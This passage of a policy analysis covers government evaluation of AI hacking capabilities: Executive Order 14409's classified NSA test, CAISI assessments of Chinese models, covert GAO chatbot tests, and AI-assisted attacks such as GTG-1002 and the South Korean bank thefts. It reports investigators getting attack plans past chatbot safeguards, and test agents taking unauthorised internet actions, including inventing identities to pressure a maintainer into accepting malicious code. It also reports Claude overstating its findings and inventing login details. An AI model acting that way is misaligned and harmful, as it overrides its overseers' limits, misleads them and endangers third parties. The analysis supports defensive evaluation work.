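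Some critics think the danger was exaggerated. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic asked the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic's own statement that many public models could find large numbers of flaws supports his first point. The stronger evidence for the danger is about exploiting flaws, since UK AISI, which does not sell the model, had seen Mythos Preview take over a whole simulated network. The critics' case is strongest against the June order, because nobody has published evidence that Amazon's jailbreak unlocked that kind of skill.

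Ee and Kraprayoon mainly object that managed access leaves out the weakest defenders, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These organisations benefit when Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a product, if they install the update, but Microsoft won't find a hospital's forgotten servers. The June expansion added some healthcare, power and water organisations, yet Glasswing still had only about 200 members. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need the most advanced tools.

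OpenAI preferred to give more people access and relax safeguards for verified users. It did this with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model for security work, and in September 2026 it released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra in stages. This approach lets more defenders start work sooner, but it also lets attackers try the public version sooner, so more depends on that version's safeguards. After Anthropic released Fable in June, the two companies' policies were fairly similar.

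Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes a service that, from 21 August, let business customers have the model scan their code and suggest repairs, but not give it other instructions. This is much safer than direct access because customers cannot ask the model to plan an attack. The service could probably have reached more defenders earlier if Anthropic had built it before the April announcement.

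On 6 October Anthropic let security professionals in general apply for its most capable models and gave those it had vetted more freedom in using them. This was six months after the announcement, and an open-weight model of similar skill was probably already available or about to appear. Mozilla and Microsoft had used the head start, but a hospital security team that applied in October got almost none of it.

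Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help such places by choosing the most exposed organisations, paying for tools that suit them and sending engineers to install the tools. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on software that finds and patches flaws in hospital systems, with realistic copies of hospital networks for testing. A government could start work like this before it knows which model will be dangerous, since the hospitals and their old equipment will be the same whichever model it is.

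## Executive Order 14409: a classified cyber test and early government access

Officials largely improvised the June restrictions on Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order for a more regular procedure. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to arrange early government access to the strongest models.

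### The clauses on testing

Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. Within 60 days they had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a *covered frontier model*. The public text doesn't include a score, a list of hacking tasks or an amount of computing power, so a developer can tell only that the label depends on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

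The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting CISA and the president's cyber and science advisers. Read literally, the order gives the director the power to set the threshold but leaves open who decides whether a particular model has reached it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and Mingyan Liu's critique *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) both assume that the director decides this too. They are probably right, since the order names no one else to do it. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, and the order does not mention the department's AI testing centre, CAISI.

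The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the *trusted partners* that will also receive the model early.

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which is earlier than public release. Some news reports, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, described the period as 30 days before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so under the order's timetable the government could have had it from 8 March, a month before the partners and three months before the public had anything similar.

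Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that developers can decline the programme but "can't decline the label", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The NSA could, for example, test a model after its release without the developer's help. The order attaches no penalty to the label, which weakens the objection, but officials might find it easier to restrict a model by other means once they had labelled it dangerous.

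Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, a software security company, argued that voluntary review is the most a president can create without Congress. He said existing national security laws give "no obvious basis" for making companies submit their models (SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*). The government can still restrict models in other ways, however. The denial of licensing powers applies only to the section on testing, and the Commerce Department soon used export controls to block Mythos 5.

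The order's section on defence may help hospitals more than the test will. Officials had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings, decide which flaws to repair first and help distribute the patches. These steps delayed repairs to open-source software after Project Glasswing. CISA also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

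### Thirty days against the measured lag

By May, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). A draft of the order that month allowed 90 days of early government access, while some in the industry wanted 14.

Open-weight models have mostly trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber tests. If the lag starts when trusted partners receive a model, early access would extend the government's window by these amounts:

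| Early access | Added to a four-month window | Added to a seven-month window |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

Getting access to a model 30 days earlier gives the government about 30 more days of warning, however long the tests take. That could be enough for a five-month patching programme to finish on time instead of a month late. But defenders gain this time only if officials can act on the result, or tell others about it, before the model's release.

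The length of early access also determines which tests evaluators can finish before anyone else has the model. CAISI took 22 days to assess the Chinese model GLM-5.2, from its release on 16 June to 8 July (NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026)). Similar work would fit into 30 days but not 14. A laboratory trial like the eight-week one with novice biologists would need most of a 90-day period.

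These periods are all too short to build a new range like UK AISI's Zero Energy, so the NSA would also need to keep unsolved tests in reserve.

### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the agencies met their 1 August deadline. The White House would not say what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

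On 4 August officials told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. The same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

This exclusion matters less for early warning than it might seem, because a new capability usually appears first in a closed model. Chinese developers would probably not have joined anyway, and the NSA can test their models once they are public. Excluding American open-weight models is a more serious mistake, because nobody can recall one if tests after its release reveal a danger.

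Cairncross argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a reasonable objection to writing particular hacking tests into law, but a much weaker one to a simple duty to notify the government of a powerful new model, because that duty would not become outdated when the model's skills changed.

By September a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A large developer can therefore plan its next release around the process, while a smaller competitor has to guess what the government will ask for.

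The public also knows little about how the framework works in practice. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but did not name any developers. Defense One noted that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a copy on a government network or testing the security of classified networks. None of these requires an unreleased model, and Kosiba's remarks do not show that companies had begun supplying models through the programme.

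GPT-6 Astra seems to be the only model publicly linked to the process by name. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted it for review, according to CBS News (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, about a month after the agencies finished the framework, so the government could have had it for close to 30 days. It is not publicly known how long the government actually had access, or whether the NSA labelled Astra a covered frontier model.

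Trump had meanwhile set other deadlines in memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which he signed three days after the order. Besides forming the partnerships with AI companies and submitting the standard testing methods, agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to complete five tasks:

- speed up the purchase of new models from several suppliers
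- start exchanging data and models with one another
- begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government
- develop a training curriculum for their staff
- write a joint strategy for managing AI risks

The reserve could give the agencies more skilled evaluators. White House officials review the testing methods, which are published only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn how good the methods are.

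### CAISI after the order

In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times. Some officials were upset with him because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The halt was not complete. CAISI published its results for one Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on 17 July, and six days later published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Under its new name, CAISSI, the centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI, according to a NIST news list. But the order's testing framework was ready by early August, and three months later the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety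 Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre as having stopped publishing its research. If the halt was meant to last only until agencies had designed the new process, it has gone on longer than intended.

In a June letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the centre's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped American developers and businesses avoid unsafe products.

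The centre receives $10 million a year, which the Associated Press put at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the British institute had almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff. The difference matters more for building cyber ranges than for running models on them, because running models is cheap while building a range takes skilled staff several months.

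CAISSI also lacks a permanent head. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was director for four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the details are uncertain. In October Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it with three other officials, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence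 Force*. It is unclear whether the force will direct the centre's work.

### Secrecy and closeness to the president

There are good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret, since leaked questions would spoil it and a detailed account of a successful attack could help someone repeat it. Semafor's *View: The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the framework's main value is the head start it gives the government, which is worth keeping private when it concerns attack and defence. The column concedes that secret tests of cars or medicines would inspire little confidence, but argues that nobody can yet certify an AI model as safe, so secrecy does not deprive the public of a meaningful safety certificate.

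The best argument for bringing evaluators closer to the president is that he and his advisers make the important decisions. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June restrictions, but that its evaluations had little influence on them. Business leaders and senior officials with access to Trump influenced them instead. An evaluator who reports to the White House might be heard before decisions are made. Supporters of the new arrangement also think it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

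Critics told the Associated Press that the same closeness could lead officials to alter or suppress findings that would embarrass the technology industry. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that without public criteria, people may suspect the government of clearing models out of favouritism or blocking them over political grudges. It accepts that the government should withhold details that would help attackers, but says there is no reason to hide the definition of a covered model.

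Secrecy can also keep accidents during testing from becoming public. In August, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Nextgov/FCW. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Other evaluators could use this disclosure to tighten their own tests, but the order does not require the NSA to disclose a similar failure.

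The NSA also has conflicting interests. It has used a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to *New York Times* reporting cited by Defense One. If the model finds a flaw in software that both sides use, the agency may want to exploit it, even though American hospitals that use the software need a patch. CISA's involvement gives defenders some say, but the NSA director makes the final determination about the model.

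The government could keep the questions and successful attacks secret and still announce promptly that a model had crossed the threshold. UK AISI did something similar when it published success rates and costs for Zero Energy. A hospital can speed up its patching after such an announcement without knowing how the attack worked.

### Which repairs would add warning time

In the Federation of American Scientists proposal, Liu mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and suitable staff. They depend on the Defense Department rather than on money from AI developers, so they would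 be more independent of the companies than of the government.

A second team would reduce the chance of missing a dangerous use. If two teams each had an independent 60 per cent chance of finding it, at least one would succeed 84 per cent of the time. Liu admits that another assessor would add time and cost. If the teams worked one after the other, they could use up much of the 30 days, so they should test the model at the same time.

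Liu also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. This would require few resources and could save time, because a water company, for example, could find out whether it qualified and prepare to use a model before it existed. Clear criteria might also have prevented the dispute over which organisations Anthropic could add to Project Glasswing.

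The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed a framework that ties warning indicators to responses agreed in advance. For example, officials could agree to release emergency money for patching hospital systems the first time an AI completely takes over a guarded test network. If agreeing on a response would otherwise take six weeks, deciding beforehand would save more time than 30 days of early access would provide, and it would not require developers' cooperation.

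Officials could also use indicators to start preparing before a model is fully capable. With an indicator set at half the steps of UK AISI's simulated company attack, they could have used some of the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview to prepare. They would still have to check each result before spending money.

Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, has proposed a centre where companies and intelligence agencies would share classified information about threats. A company can see someone repeatedly asking its model about a certain kind of attack, and an intelligence agency may know who that person works for. The clearinghouse in Trump's order deals with software flaws instead, although NSPM-11 allows agencies to share threat intelligence with willing companies. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026)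 also recommended sharing threat information.

If an adversary develops a dangerous capability first, the NSA will not discover this through early access to American models. Intelligence shared through Hersman's centre might reveal it, but companies and agencies would need to trust each other. That trust may be hard to build, because the Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the company has gone to court over the designation.

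Responses agreed in advance would probably add the most usable time against threats that evaluators can already measure. A sharing centre would take longer to set up, but it is more likely to reveal a capability that first appears abroad.

### What a cyber test would miss

A model trained on genetic data might help a state laboratory design a virus, but it would never become a covered frontier model, because it cannot hack. General-purpose models are more likely to be covered, but a month of cyber tests would not show whether they could help with biological or chemical weapons.

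The test would also miss a chatbot's ability to help with attacks using ordinary explosives, since that doesn't require skill at hacking. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested four popular chatbots and got workable plans for physical attacks from all of them, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

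The biological and chemical evaluations that NIST lists for CAISI are unclassified, so they cannot replace tests that rely on classified information, like those the NNSA ran on Claude.

The agencies could fix part of this with little extra effort. While the NSA tests a model's hacking skills, biologists and chemists could test the same model, starting with question sets that take days rather than weeks.

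## Evaluation after release: Chinese models, covert tests and recorded attacks

The White House left open-weight models out of its testing programme, so American evaluators usually get such a model on the same day as everyone else. If early warning is possible only before a capability has spread, their results come too late to help. Evidence on whether it is also possible afterwards comes from the US government's tests of Chinese models, a secret test of chatbots already on sale, and attacks in which investigators have found traces of AI.

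### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models on 19 benchmarks, and ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. By July 2026, CAISI had published four more evaluations, the last jointly with UK AISI.

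| Chinese model | Results published | Its hacking result | Best American result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | 40% on Cybench | 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on Cybench | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 32% on CTF-Archive | 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 39% on CTF-Archive | 71% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 of 32 steps on "The Last Ones" | 28.5 of 32 steps |

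Cybench and CTF-Archive are sets of capture-the-flag tasks, and the last row gives average progress through UK AISI's simulated company network. Relying on a single test can be misleading. Kimi K2 Thinking did no better than DeepSeek V3.1 on Cybench, but scored 50.5 per cent to V3.1's 36.7 on CVE-Bench, another hacking test. CAISI described the overall improvement as modest.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. It gave each model a single capability score across five equally weighted subjects, using a form of item response theory, the method that Ellison and colleagues applied to biology tests. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's closest match was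 GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own tests implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro got 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78.

Readers had some reason to suspect bias, because CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American business. The department's head, Howard Lutnick, responded to the 2025 results by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. These are good precautions, and CAISI's estimate is probably more reliable than DeepSeek's.

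An average over five subjects is the wrong figure for a government mainly worried about cyberattacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. A government that planned by the overall figure would have expected two more months to prepare than it had.

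Evaluators had an unusual chance to test Kimi K3, an open-weight model, before its weights were public. Moonshot AI began offering the model on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. NIST published the joint assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in one of ten attempts. In 41 tasks on building exploits, it never produced the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, while the best American models produced one in about 20. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot then released the weights.

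This seems to be the last full evaluation of a Chinese model that CAISI published before it stopped. There may be a later one, because the House Homeland Security Committee cites a NIST judgement that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model released until then.

All these evaluations may understate what an attacker could do. CAISI gave V4 Pro a budget of about one million tokens for each hacking task. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output, so a criminal could easily afford the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allows on its ranges.

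CAISI also left the models' trained refusals in place. This probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since it never refused in a separate check on ten exploit-building tasks. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but CAISI called the model's safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it, because users can remove the refusals.

### Absolute capability and relative lag

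In June 2026 Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, criticised the CAISI programme in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (Remler, 2026). He pointed out that the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model's release and after analysts had finished the technical work. He wanted the department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each release, and the Energy Department to start a classified programme of adversarial tests.

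He mainly argued that governments should measure what Chinese models can do and worry less about how far they trail American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous even if a better one exists. A policy based on rankings also makes officials complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks.

Absolute tests of capability are right for deciding which defences a country needs now. A hospital with an unpatched server is no safer because the model used to attack it is four months behind the best. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models and could still take over a small network. But officials also need to know how far open models lag behind closed ones, so they can estimate when the next capability will reach attackers. If only a closed model has that capability today, an absolute test of the open models can't provide that estimate.

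The 72-hour deadline is demanding but partly achievable. Evaluators could run question sets and ten attempts on an existing range in three days, and add slower tests later. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 nine days before publishing it, so it could have released the results more than a week sooner.

Remler thinks the greatest risks come from China's political system, in which no company can refuse to help the state. That is a good reason to search Chinese models for hidden behaviour, but a model's origin matters little to a criminal who downloads it, so the same quick tests should also cover American open-weight models.

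### What public models reveal about private ones

A test of a released model shows only the minimum that its developer or government can do. Either may have a stronger unreleased model, or a version trained on secret data.

GLM-5.3 shows how soon that minimum can become outdated. CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2 on 17 July, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four weeks later. The two models had the same base, and Z.ai attributed every improvement to further training, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). In CAISI's exploit-building test, GLM-5.2 had scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, by September an American developer had reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview.

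Z.ai was probably working on GLM-5.3 while CAISI was finishing its report on GLM-5.2. The company then published the new model and its hacking scores, partly to attract customers, but an intelligence service that trained GLM-5.2 further for its own use would have published nothing.

Evaluators could learn more about such private versions by doing the further training themselves, as Zelikow and colleagues proposed. The objection that this creates a dangerous model is weaker when the original model is already public, because an enemy can do the same training. If CAISI had trained GLM-5.2 in June to build exploits, it might have foreseen roughly what GLM-5.3 could do, though the training would have required a lot of computing power and good data.

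Even this method depends on China continuing to release strong models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced ones. This would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities to criminals, but American evaluators would lose their best evidence about Chinese progress.

### Covert tests of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested a different kind of released model, the hosted chatbot, whose developer can change the safeguards at any time.

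In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which they had picked using survey and web traffic data. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned two of the platforms to a scenario in which an attacker wants to kill many people with an explosive device, and the other two to one in which an attacker wants to cause economic harm by damaging the electrical grid.

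Each of the four platforms at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators still got usable information from each in under 12 hours. They assembled it into plans and checked what they safely could through research, surveillance and consultations with experts. GAO judged the plans largely viable, but noted that a real attack's success would depend on many things a chatbot cannot provide. It finished its report on 16 October and published it on 18 November, without the prompts or methods the investigators had used to get past the safeguards.

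The result shows that a determined user could get such help from each platform at least once, but gives almost no indication of how often. One success in one test is compatible with any true success rate from about 3 per cent to 100 per cent, so nobody can use the results to rank the four companies. Anthropic said GAO had run too few trials for statistical significance or comparisons between platforms, and GAO agreed.

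The tests also did not measure uplift, because no second team tried to write the same plans with only a search engine. GAO accepted that the details were "not novel" and that many were available online, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). GAO thought AI had cut to a few hours work that could have taken weeks or months. That estimate may be right, but it comes from people who could also draw on outside sources and professional experience. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify which details in the plans came from the chatbot and which came from elsewhere.

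GAO could have answered this fairly cheaply. It could have given the same scenarios to 20 teams, half of them without AI, and asked experts to score the plans without knowing which teams had used AI. That would have been a small version of RAND's planning exercise with current models. The investigators would not have had to publish anything more sensitive than the average scores.

The warning could still be useful even though the chatbots had been on sale for months, because the companies can tighten the safeguards for every user of the hosted service. According to FedScoop, GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. A company can use such prompts to look for other accounts that behaved the same way.

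GAO was slow to tell the public. It published its report at least five months after the tests, and in that time the companies released newer models that it had not tested. Agencies that do such tests could tell the developers what they found within days and publish a short notice within weeks.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported

In November 2025 Anthropic described what it called the first reported case of cyber-espionage carried out largely by AI. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. By Anthropic's account, the group used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people made a small number of important decisions. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

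Security researchers outside Anthropic were sceptical, partly because the company had not published technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that would have let others check its account. Some critics also thought it had exaggerated the AI's role, because the group relied mostly on ordinary hacking tools and few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and invented login details. A year later, the Tom's Hardware article *Hackers suspected of using AI agents for cyberattacks on South Korean banks* still described the Chinese state's role as alleged.

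The doubts are more about who was responsible and how much was automated than about whether someone misused Claude. Anthropic could see the conversations, so it was well placed to know what the users had asked for, but it was less able to know who they were or what happened on the victims' networks.

In 2024 Zelikow and colleagues warned that AI might let less-skilled hackers do what only the best could do before. But if Anthropic is right about GTG-1002, its members were already skilled, and they mainly gained speed and the ability to attack many organisations at once. The public tests of the time could not measure these gains, because they gave a model one task or one network at a time. An evaluator could measure them by giving a small team of professionals 30 simulated networks and counting how many they enter in a week with and without AI.

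Tom's Hardware also mentions a security company's claim, made a few months later, that hackers linked to China had attacked Taiwan with AI that worked by itself from beginning to end. That would go further than GTG-1002, but one company's claim is weak evidence.

### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

In the best-documented criminal case, seven South Korean financial firms, including three of the largest commercial banks, reported from 1 October 2026 that attackers had stolen customer information. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that more than 67,000 people were affected. The stolen data included names, contact details, incomes and loan limits. Officials found no sign that the attackers had obtained anything they could use directly to make payments.

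Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server linked to the attacks. ARTEX is a Chinese-language tool that uses AI to search for weaknesses and plan how to break in. The American security company CrowdStrike concluded that the attacker ran ARTEX mainly with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, according to The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026).

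How much the AI did by itself is uncertain. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that, as of 6 October, the authorities had not definitively established that AI carried out the attacks. The main evidence that AI played a large role is the speed of the attacks. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said that human hackers would need weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale.

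The attackers avoided the banks' core networks and repeatedly tried to break into the less protected systems that employees, contractors and loan agents use. They probably also tried passwords stolen from other services. The three big banks had spent nearly $92 million on information security in the previous year, but an automated attacker can keep trying until it finds a neglected system.

The July assessment of Kimi K3 had come close to describing this attack. Ten weeks before the first Korean reports, the evaluators warned that an open-weight model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself. A bank that read the warning carefully might have thought of its contractors. But the evaluators had tested a different model, had given it network access from the start, and could not have known which country or industry attackers would choose.

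### What a developer can see

Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service. A developer can see a user's requests, link accounts that behave alike, notice when one user targets many organisations and cut off access during an attack. Monitoring does not prevent all misuse. Anthropic caught the group only after it had broken into some targets, and GAO's investigators got what they wanted despite triggering the platforms' safeguards.

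People can run an open-weight model without any commercial provider, as Axios noted in its report on GLM-5.2, so there may be nobody to notice misuse. In the Korean case, CrowdStrike learned from records on the server which models the attacker had used, according to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*. A more careful attacker would have deleted those records. Some users pay a company to host open-weight models, and that company could keep records and look for abuse, but an attacker who expects this can rent ordinary computers instead.

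The public record of misuse is therefore a poor guide to which models attackers prefer. Suppose criminals carry out 100 attacks with hosted models and 300 with open-weight models, and investigators identify half of the first group and a tenth of the second. The record would then contain 50 attacks with hosted models and 30 with open-weight models, even though criminals used open-weight models in three times as many attacks.

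ARTEX shows that attack tools are as hard to recall as model weights. After the attacks, its developer stopped updating the tool and said it would no longer be open-source. Criminals won't get future updates, but they can keep using the copies they have.

### Whether warning is possible only before the spread

The Korean case gives a rough idea of how much time remains after a release. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, one of the models the attacker used, around 28 August, and the first firms reported thefts 34 days later. A warning published within 72 hours of the release would have given the banks up to 31 days to act. CAISI took 31 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the same delay here would have left the banks three days.

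Thirty-one days is enough time to make contractors and loan agents change reused passwords and confirm each login on a second device. Those two measures alone might have stopped some of the thefts. But the banks might not have taken them, since they had heard general warnings about AI hacking all year. The calculation also favors the evaluators, because GLM-5.3 was not the attacker's main model and the intrusions may have begun before anyone noticed them.

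So a warning after release can still be early enough for defences that take a few weeks, if evaluators keep their tests ready.

The Korean case also supports Toner's warning that models can become more dangerous after release. The attacker connected a DeepSeek model to ARTEX, which gave the model abilities it lacked in a chat window. ARTEX was open-source, so evaluators could have tested it with the leading open-weight models on a cyber range and warned about the combination.

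This supports the view of Zelikow and colleagues that evaluation becomes more necessary if nothing stops the spread of advanced models. A government most needs to know which attacks to expect and which defences to buy first when it cannot control who has a capability. But the value of a late evaluation depends on whether defences can still be ready in time. Once the weights are released, nobody can withdraw them, limit them to trusted defenders or watch everyone who uses them.

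"Only" is therefore too strong for cyberattacks. Defenders can do a lot in a month, and a country can recover from most single attacks. The word is more accurate for a model that would help someone make a pandemic virus. An attacker might still need months of laboratory work after the release, which would leave time to tighten DNA screening and expand disease monitoring. But a vaccine programme that takes years would have to begin before the release, and the first successful attack could kill too many people for a government to rely on learning from it.
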